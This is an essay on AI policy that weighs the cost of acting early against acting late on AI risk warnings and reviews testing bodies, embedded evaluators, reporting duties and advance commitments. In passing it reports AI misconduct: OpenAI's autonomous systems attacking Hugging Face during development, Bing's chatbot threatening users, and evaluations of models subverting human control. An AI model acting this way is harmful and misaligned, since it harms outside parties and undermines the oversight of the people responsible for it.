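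Officials' actions in 2026 count against a strong version of Leicht's claim. The White House was circulating a draft order on model review within a month of the Mythos announcement, so memories of GPT-2 and the biological warnings can't have delayed it for long. The maintainers of curl had received worthless AI bug reports for a year, but they still adopted AI tools once competent people showed them real bugs. In both cases, somebody could check the new warning directly without trusting whoever had given the old ones.

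The effect may be stronger for dangers that nobody can check yet. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. This could reflect fatigue with earlier warnings, but it could just as easily reflect a new administration's dislike of regulation and worry about China. The claim that past AI warnings have made officials doubt later ones therefore rests on anecdote and on the analogy with tornadoes. A better test would be to ask officials who heard the biological warnings of 2023, and officials who did not, to judge the same new evidence.

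### How common are false alarms in regulation?

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that somebody had described as regulation of a danger that didn't exist, a mistake that critics often blame on precaution. It counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted and later science gave high confidence that the suspected risk was absent, and four cases qualified. The table uses the classification in a later and fuller account, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

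| Verdict on the alleged false positive | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Somebody raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
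| The regulation was a false positive | 4 | Swine flu in the United States, 1976 |

The swine flu alarm was the most harmful of the four. In January 1976 a new strain infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey and one died. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would "rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but others feared that distribution would then take too long. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government stopped vaccinations in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and the programme and the compensation that followed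 cost more than $200 million.

Hansen and Tickner still consider Ford's decision defensible given what scientists knew at the time. The other three false positives did less damage: a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on the use of radiation to preserve food, and extra planting of maize against a crop disease that returned in a milder form. The false alarms about saccharin and food irradiation did little harm to consumers because they had alternatives. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

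Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the review labelled many uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. The review sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria can make even an imaginary risk look real, which would be another explanation for why the review found so few false positives.

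The way the review chose its cases also makes it likely to have undercounted false positives. It relied largely on a few books and reports by critics of regulation, so it would miss unnecessary rules that nobody had complained about. A ban can also discourage the research that would have shown a product to be safe, which leaves the case permanently classified as uncertain. If all 32 uncertain risks turned out to be imaginary, false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the total.

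The review also leaves out alarms that governments resisted, which can still do harm. British parents vaccinated fewer children after the MMR scare, although health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout. Counting that scare as a false alarm seems right for a comparison with AI, because most AI warnings so far have led to little regulation.

Even a perfect classification of the 88 cases would not show how often precaution goes wrong, because that would require a list of all the precautionary measures governments have taken, including those that nobody has ever called a mistake.

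## How should the cost of acting late be weighed against the cost of acting early?

An official responding to a warning about AI can't yet know whether it is premature, but can still ask how much evidence a particular measure needs. That depends on what the measure costs, whether it can be reversed and how much harm it would prevent. Thin evidence can be enough to justify a testing programme but fall far short of justifying a ban.

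### How likely does a danger have to be?

Suppose a harm would cost L and has probability p of happening. A measure costs C whether or not the harm comes, and would avert a share e of the loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − e) × L, plus the cost C. The measure is worth taking if the second total is smaller, which simplifies to:

p × e × L > C

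The probability at which the measure just pays for itself is therefore:

p = C / (e × L)

The table applies this to two measures against a possible loss of $10 billion. All the figures are invented.

| | Testing programme | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $20 million | $6 billion |
| Share of the loss averted (e) | 10% | 80% |
| Loss averted if the danger is real (e × L) | $1 billion | $8 billion |
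| Probability needed | 2% | 75% |
| Expected saving if the probability is 10% | $100 million | $800 million |

At a probability of 10%, the testing programme's expected savings are five times its cost, but the ban would cost 7.5 times as much as it is expected to save. Two officials who fully agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether it is "good enough", because one is considering tests and the other a ban.

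So a false alarm is weak evidence of bad judgement. A government that started such a testing programme against ten separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of being real, would on average find nothing nine times, but it would spend $200 million to avert $1 billion of damage. Even the American swine flu campaign of 1976 may have been a reasonable bet. If a repeat of 1918 would have cost the country $100 billion, and vaccination would have averted half of that (both figures are invented), a $200 million campaign was worth its price as long as the chance of a repeat was above 0.4%.

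Tests can also be valuable for the information they provide. Suppose a test would settle whether the $10 billion danger is real. There is a 10% chance that it is, in which case officials could impose the ban and come out $2 billion ahead. The result is therefore worth up to $200 million, even if the test itself prevents no harm. This assumes that officials would impose the ban if the test confirmed the danger, and that the ban would still work at that point.

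### What if nobody knows the probability?

The rule works badly for catastrophes, because a very large L makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares AI with asteroids, which NASA has spent about $150 million a year to find and track. If a large impact would cost $100 trillion and tracking would avert a tenth of that (both figures are again invented), the spending is justified once the yearly probability of an impact exceeds about 1 in 67,000. Few people object to the spending, because the sum is small and tracking asteroids doesn't restrict what anyone can do.

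Restrictions on AI can cost much more, and their costs are hard to count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, limits that hinder defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody starts. It warns that the argument from catastrophic risk, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

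Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that any probability given for the risks of superhuman AI is meaningless, because there is no record comparable to the one astronomers use to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth. This is a serious objection to a precise figure, but the rule often doesn't require one. An official who can't tell whether the probability is 5% or 50% should still fund the testing programme in the table, which is justified above 2%, and reject the ban, which is justified only above 75%. A more precise estimate matters only for measures with thresholds between 5% and 50%.

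A Lawfare article describes another approach, called maximin, for new technologies that create a real risk of catastrophe. Policymakers choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They don't need to estimate probabilities, but the weakness of this approach is that it ignores how likely each outcome is. In the example above, the worst outcome is a loss of $10 billion without any measure, just over $9 billion with testing and $8 billion with the ban. Policymakers using maximin would therefore choose the ban, even if the danger had only a 1% chance of being real. Maximin is easier to defend when nobody could recover from the worst outcome, such as human extinction, but even then people can imagine terrible consequences of regulation, such as a cure that is never developed.

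### What does a delay multiply?

The rule also leaves out time. If the length of hacking task that a model can complete doubles every d months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(D/d) during a delay of D months. The table uses AISI's two estimates of d, from November 2025 and February 2026.

| Delay | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
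| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |

An official who can act within three months hardly needs to know which estimate is right, but for a law that takes two years, the estimates differ by a factor of more than four.

The table's figures of 2.8 and 5.9 for a year's delay do not measure how much worse the damage gets. If a useful break-in takes an expert ten hours, a model that can only do one-hour tasks may help an attacker no more than one that can only do half-hour tasks. Harm can therefore stay flat through several doublings of task length and then rise suddenly. Harm also requires people who want to attack, access to a good model and targets with unpatched flaws. There is no reason for any of these to double every few months, and defenders use the same models.

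Actual attacks have grown more slowly than ability. By Google's count, the number of software flaws that attackers used each month rose by about 70% between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are ten months apart, and in that time the length of task would have grown by a factor of 2.4 at the slower rate and 4.4 at the faster one. The comparison is rough, because many of the attackers may not have used AI and some flaws do much more damage than others. But a forecast of attacks based on the doubling rate would have been far too high.

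A smooth growth trend can also understate the danger of a short delay, because ability sometimes jumps from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, although AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, which ordinary users can't do. A short delay may do no harm if no such model is released during it, but if one is, defenders can face a much more capable attacker.

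### How much warning is enough?

Waiting for a clear warning is safe if the warning comes early enough. If a defence takes T months to put in place and the warning comes W months before the harm, people who start work only when the warning comes are unprotected for T − W months. If W is longer than T, they lose nothing by waiting.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a rough idea of W for hacking. AISI compared the best models that anyone can download with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore had about 4 to 7 months before attackers could download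 something similar, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

If open models kept trailing closed ones by the same amount of time, a downloadable equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in capability. Open models are also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model.

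Four months is plenty of time for a well-staffed company to patch a browser, but many open-source projects were still far behind seven months after the Mythos announcement. For biological defences, four months is far too short. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and systems for spotting new pathogens all have long lead times. If one of these takes 24 months and the warning comes 6 months ahead of the threat, people go unprotected for 18 months. Anyone who wants such a defence in time has to start work on the basis of a forecast, when p is still low and disputed, and accept that the work may prove unnecessary.

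Some decisions can't be reversed, however good the later evidence is. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), it can't recall the copies. Leicht and Phillips-Robins make the same point about selling advanced chips abroad. If the US armed forces come to depend on AI while chips are scarce, the government can't recover chips that companies exported years earlier.

Withholding a model is easier to reverse than releasing it, since a developer can publish next month what it keeps private today. That favours caution about releasing a model whose abilities nobody has tested. But waiting also delays the benefits of open models, which let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and do safety research that needs access to the weights. Delaying chip sales is harder to reverse than delaying a model release, because a buyer who is turned away may build up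 another supplier and never come back.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to AI. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay may have irreversible consequences. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) objects that the principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". The principle can't settle how much a government should spend or forbid. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, covers only "cost-effective measures", so the decision still depends on C, e, L and p.

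### When is it better to wait?

Measures can be irreversible as well, which makes waiting more valuable. Suppose there is a 60% probability that a danger is real, and a permanent licensing law would cost $4 billion and avert $8 billion of damage if it is. The law is worth passing under the simple rule, because its expected saving of $4.8 billion exceeds its cost. But if a year of research will show whether the danger is real, the legislature can wait and pass the law only if it is needed. If the delay does no harm, waiting has an expected gain of 0.6 × ($8 billion − $4 billion) = $2.4 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for acting now.

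More generally, waiting is better as long as:

p × x < (1 − p) × K

Here x is the benefit lost by waiting if the danger is real, and K is the part of the cost that can't be recovered if it isn't. In the example K is the full $4 billion, so acting now is better only if waiting a year would lose more than about $2.7 billion, a third of what the law could save. If the legislature could instead repeal the law after a year at a total cost of $500 million, that threshold would fall to about $330 million. Justifying a law that is easy to repeal therefore takes much less evidence than justifying a permanent one.

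All this assumes that the year of research will settle the question, but it may not. For example, several years of studies on AI and biological weapons have not established whether AI could enable a novice to carry out an attack. A legislature that waits for an answer and doesn't get one still loses x.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues for waiting because, in Robert Wiblin's summary, early rules shape everything that follows and premature ones could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent. Ball opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass-casualty disasters. He supports its successor, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Ball also puts the chance that AI will generally surpass humans within 20 years at 80 to 90%. So a person can expect enormous change from AI and still want to wait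 if K is large.

The size of K for AI rules is uncertain, but governments seem able to relax them fairly easily, as President Trump did by revoking the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expected the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, but the EU postponed many of its duties less than two years after it came into force. Companies push hard for relief from rules that cost them money, which makes such rules less permanent than Ball fears. Some of the damage may still last, since a small firm that drops a product because of a rule probably won't revive it when the rule is lifted.

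Sometimes the slow part of a response can start early while the irreversible part waits. In 1976, for example, one suggestion was to make the swine flu vaccine but store it, since manufacturing took months and an injection could not be undone. Those who objected feared that distribution would be too slow if a pandemic began. Storing the vaccine would have spared the people who developed a nerve disease after vaccination, but in a real pandemic the delay might have led to many more deaths.

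### What do the main positions depend on?

The people who argue about when to regulate AI often disagree about facts as well as about how cautious to be.

Some critics of precaution want to wait until there is experience to base rules on. In his chapter *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), the law professor John McGinnis calls the case against regulating now for AI's existential risks "overwhelming". According to chandsooran's summary in *Cochrane’s Law*, the economist John Cochrane goes further and would not regulate AI at all until people have seen what it does and what costs it imposes.

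This works if the first harms are small enough to survive and early enough to learn from. Many kinds of AI harm have met both conditions, as when lawyers were fined in 2023 for citing invented cases in a court filing. But waiting for an outbreak would be a bad way to learn about engineered pathogens. The absence of an AI catastrophe since the chapter appeared in July 2022 is only weak support for its argument, because hardly anyone who worried about existential risk expected one within four years.

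In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have more time to adapt. They distinguish between the invention of an ability and its spread through the economy, which takes time because people and organisations change their habits slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors that already worked. If AI spreads at a similar pace, they argue, people can notice problems and deal with them as they arise, and policymakers should focus on making society more resilient.

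Their argument holds only if harmful uses spread about as slowly as useful ones. A criminal needs only access to a new model, while a hospital also needs approval, training and insurance before relying on it. The surge of AI-assisted reports to the curl project in early 2026 shows that at least one use of AI spread within months. Defences can also spread slowly, since many users put off installing patches. If attackers adopt AI quickly and defenders adopt it as slowly as factories adopted electric motors, slow diffusion increases the danger.

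*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* partly agrees with them that real-world obstacles help determine whether a new ability favours attackers or defenders. It still advises security officials to plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because unneeded testing facilities cost far less than being caught unprepared. This argument supports the measures in the cheap column of the first table, but the same evidence doesn't support expensive restrictions.

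Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding a lot of evidence before regulating can stop that evidence from appearing. Companies know most about their own systems and publish selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and a run of successes can hide a serious fault. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 flight that killed its crew. Industries have also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

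Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. Thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce information. They have a small C, and the information makes it more likely that waiting will settle the question.

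The factual question is whether process rules are cheap and produce information that changes decisions. Casper and colleagues describe the worst case for registration as some unnecessary paperwork, which is believable for companies that spend billions on their models but less so for small ones. The AI Act's requirement for a quality management system is also a process rule, and it could be very expensive for a small firm. It is too early to tell how useful the information will be, since the Commission has only recently begun to request it. The historical examples of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change were all real dangers, so they can't show how often a request for more evidence is reasonable.

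The two sides of this dispute are closer in practice than they sound. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), partly because it did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. But the article calls for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal", which is roughly when K is large, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing many of the same policies.

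Kolt and colleagues, a group of two legal scholars and a mathematician, give the most direct argument that acting late costs more than acting early. They treat AI as part of a complex system, whose parts affect one another, so a small fault can spread. A flaw in one widely used model can appear in every product built on it, and if some of those products run power or water supplies, one failure can cause others. The costs of delay are therefore "often multiplicative", while the costs of acting early, such as extra safeguards after a worrying interim test, are "often linear and additive". Regulators should therefore be willing to act on incomplete results. The case for a strong intervention may also weaken with time, because the intervention may no longer work once the evidence is complete.

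The conclusion follows only if one AI failure causes others. Kolt and colleagues say so, and treat how closely AI is connected to other systems as central. Most of the harms of late recognition documented so far don't lead to further harms in this way. Each month that schools went without advice on ChatGPT was about as bad as the month before, and so was each month without a better weather forecast. The harms of early action can multiply too. If a rule drives small developers out of the market, the remaining companies gain money and influence that help them shape the next rule.

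### How good is the comparison with COVID-19?

Kolt and colleagues illustrate their argument with pandemics, where a lockdown works best before the disease has spread. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) also compares AI with COVID-19. It notes that the World Health Organization called February 2020 "a lost month", and warns that waiting for perfect information about AI could be just as damaging.

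Britain has an official estimate of how many deaths a short delay may have caused during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government advised people to keep their distance from 16 March 2020 and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. According to the modelling it relies on, England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July. The chair's statement on the *Module 2 Report* gives this as a reduction of 48%, so in the model the week's delay almost doubled the number of deaths. The chair said the delay "may have cost lives", since the figure depends on a model of something that didn't happen.

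Even in an epidemic, the harm grew more slowly than infections. British scientists estimated at the time that infections were doubling every three or four days, which would roughly quadruple them in a week. The modelled deaths only doubled, probably because the advice of 16 March and people's own caution were already slowing the spread. Hacking ability is much more loosely connected to harm than infections are to deaths, so its doubling time is an even worse guide to how much harm a delay would do.

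AI differs from COVID-19 in several other ways:

- Each infected person infects others, but a better model doesn't produce more attacks by itself. The closest parallel is a program that copies itself, such as the Morris worm, which brought about 10% of the early internet to a halt within a day in 1988. An AI system that could break into computers and spread in the same way would make the comparison a good one.
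- By mid-March 2020 ministers had good reason to think a lockdown would work, because China had already used one to bring its outbreak under control. Nobody has comparable evidence of how much harm an AI licensing law would avert.
- Hospitals counted admissions and deaths every day, so officials could find out within weeks whether a measure was working. There is no daily count of attacks that used AI.
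- A government with emergency powers can close shops and schools within days. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took more than four years from proposal to effect.

People remember COVID-19 because the danger was real. An official who had learned from swine flu in 1976 would have drawn the opposite lesson, that it is better to wait for a clearer sign, so a fair comparison needs both cases.

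Another of the inquiry's findings applies more directly to AI. It suggests that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced milder restrictions sooner. Delay can therefore raise C as well as reduce e, because milder measures stop being enough. Similarly, the American ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026 might have been narrower if officials had already had a tested procedure for dealing with a reported jailbreak.

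## Which preparations are worth making before the evidence is in?

Under the threshold formula, a cheap measure can be worth taking even when the danger is unlikely and the measure would help only a little. Several such measures already exist, at least as pilots. They mostly give officials better information or settle in advance how to act on it, so they would waste little more than some money and paperwork if the expected advance never came. Their results so far are mixed, mainly because many depend on the goodwill of the companies they are supposed to check.

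| Measure | Delay it mainly shortens | Cost if the advance proves unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Recognition lag | About $90 million a year for Britain and the United States together |
| Evaluators inside companies | Recognition lag | Mostly the companies' money, and some risk of leaks |
| Reporting duties | Recognition lag | Paperwork, which is harder on small firms |
| Commitments set in advance | Response lag | The cost of building safeguards that nobody needs |
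| Rules that officials can update | Response lag | Uncertainty for companies about future rules |
| Government use of AI | Recognition lag and lead time | Spending on tools and training, some of it useful anyway |
| Standing legal powers | Response lag and lead time | Staff costs, and the risk of misuse |

### Government testing

Governments test frontier models so that officials don't have to rely on what developers tell them. Britain founded AISI for this purpose in November 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting excellent technical people for less than companies pay. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its early access has been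 under threat.

The American body, CAISI, is in much worse shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, would fill in. In November CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head.

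CAISI has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to suit the industry, although others think closer ties might bring CAISI more influence and money. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself protect its findings from political pressure.

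Spending on testing is easy to justify. If testing would avert 5% of a $100 billion loss (both figures are invented), $90 million a year is worth spending once the yearly chance of that loss is above 1.8%. It is harder to show that testing leads to action. AISI's results in 2025 were good evidence that AI hacking ability was growing, but American agencies did not get faster patching deadlines until June 2026. A testing body that keeps its results private can help only its own government recognise advances sooner, so CAISI could probably do more good by publishing its results again than by running more tests.

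A legal right of access would protect AISI against a company that stopped cooperating. The European Commission has had such a right for general-purpose models since August 2026. A right for AISI might add little while companies cooperate, since testers also need a developer's help to understand an unfinished model.

### Evaluators inside companies

Outsiders used to test models mostly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company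 that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, long before the final version that outsiders would have tested.

After details of that attack came out, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

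Anthropic can still keep much of the evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material, but readers cannot check many of its reasons.

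OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the assessors' announcements with the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
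| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say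 so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise promised to explain the conditions its staff would work under.

These terms give assessors less access than most people would expect an employee to have. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Outsiders learn which questions to ask by talking to staff. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but thinks it doesn't meet the promise Sam Altman made in September.

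A more basic objection concerns independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses the ties. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

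Funding raises the same worry. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, over four times what AISI and CAISI spend. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

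Embedded evaluators are still worth having, because they cost taxpayers almost nothing and the public would not have had METR's estimate without them. A legislature could answer much of Gyges' objection by giving evaluators a legal right of access and paying them from a levy on developers.

### Duties to report

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that California adopt "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that help governments find out what is happening. Developers would publish information about their safety practices, testing before release and the effects of their models. The law would protect employees who report dangers and outside researchers who test models in good faith. Developers or users would also report harmful incidents after release, as doctors report bad reactions to a medicine. Bommasani and colleagues think existing regulators could deal with many of the problems these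 reports uncover.

California adopted part of this in September 2025 with SB 53, which gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Britain may go further. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will look at how to identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a certain kind of AI accident happens once every ten years on average, with 20 near misses for each accident (both figures are invented). Officials who count only accidents would wait an average of ten years for their first evidence, while those who also count near misses would wait about six months.

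Evidence that reporting works comes mainly from other fields. In 1976, doctors' reports of a rare nerve disease led the American government to stop its swine flu vaccinations within three months of the first injections. AI incidents are harder to count. Doctors know which patients had the vaccine, but a company that has been hacked may never learn whether the attacker used AI. Developers can also under-report, so employees who report incidents need protection. Worthless reports can also overwhelm the people receiving them, as happened to the curl project. Someone has to read the reports, and the salaries for this work may be the scheme's largest cost to the government.

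### Commitments set in advance

A company or government can decide before a test what it will do if the result is bad, as Bengio suggested, so that nobody has to argue about it during a crisis.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a well-known example. It lists dangerous abilities and the protections a model with each ability needs. One such ability is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic could release a model with this ability only after adding safeguards against such misuse and improving security against theft.

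In May 2025 Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established that it was. The protections were in place on the day of release, so there was practically no response lag. This was possible only because Anthropic had begun building the filters while the danger was still hypothetical. If it turns out that the model couldn't have helped anyone make a weapon, the downside will have been the extra computing and some refusals of harmless questions.

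The main objection is that a company can rewrite its own commitment. About a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders with access to the systems that handle the model. In February 2026 it dropped its earlier promise to stop training if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. There may be good reasons to revise a policy written in 2023, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed its policy for those reasons or because the commitment had become inconvenient.

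Thresholds can also be too vague to settle an argument. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. It still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own later tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against Gyges' view of METR.

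METR found such a speed-up in its November assessment. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A threshold that includes expectations gives earlier warning than one that requires observed results. But it also leaves the company to judge when it has met the threshold, and an advance commitment is supposed to remove that kind of decision.

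Governments could use the same method for their own decisions, such as what to do about a reported jailbreak.

### Rules built to be updated

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but gives little detail on how. The details are in a Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they are obeying the law. The safety chapter covers loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with hacking or making weapons. Each company that signs this chapter has to write its own safety framework, set the levels of risk at which it will take further measures, and keep the framework up to date.

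This arrangement shortens the delay in responding to later advances, because officials can have the code revised without amending the Act. Independent experts wrote the first version in about nine months, whereas the Act took more than three years. They still finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and just over three weeks before the duties applied. The Commission can also change the Act's threshold for the most capable models, currently 10²⁵ operations of training compute, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This power may prove important because developers can now improve models without longer training runs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the same flexibility, including the option to replace a measure when it stops working.

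If AI progress slowed, the code would require little of companies beyond the paperwork they already do. But a rule that officials can tighten quickly makes it harder for companies to plan, because they need to know whether a product will still be legal in two years. Officials can loosen such a rule just as quickly, perhaps after lobbying that attracts less attention than a vote in the Parliament would. Signing the code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, although both still have to obey the Act.

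The first version shows that experts can write detailed rules much faster than legislators can pass a law, but not that officials will revise the rules promptly when AI gains a new ability. A sudden improvement, like the one in hacking in April 2026, is a better test of that.

### Government use of AI

Officials who use AI in their own work can find out what it does without waiting for a report. *The AI Adoption Gap*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector. If the gap grows, the government may become unable to oversee companies with much better tools or to respond to AI emergencies. It may then adopt AI in a rush during a crisis, when mistakes are most likely. Forethought recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and modernising the government's data systems. In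 case adoption stays slow, it also suggests preparing teams of experts who could join the government at short notice.

Pilot projects in Britain offer some evidence that this can work. The Cabinet Office reports that two of them helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. These may include false alarms, since people who check AI findings often reject some of them, as the curl team did. Even so, a department that fixes its own software with AI gets safer systems and direct experience of what attackers could do with the same tools.

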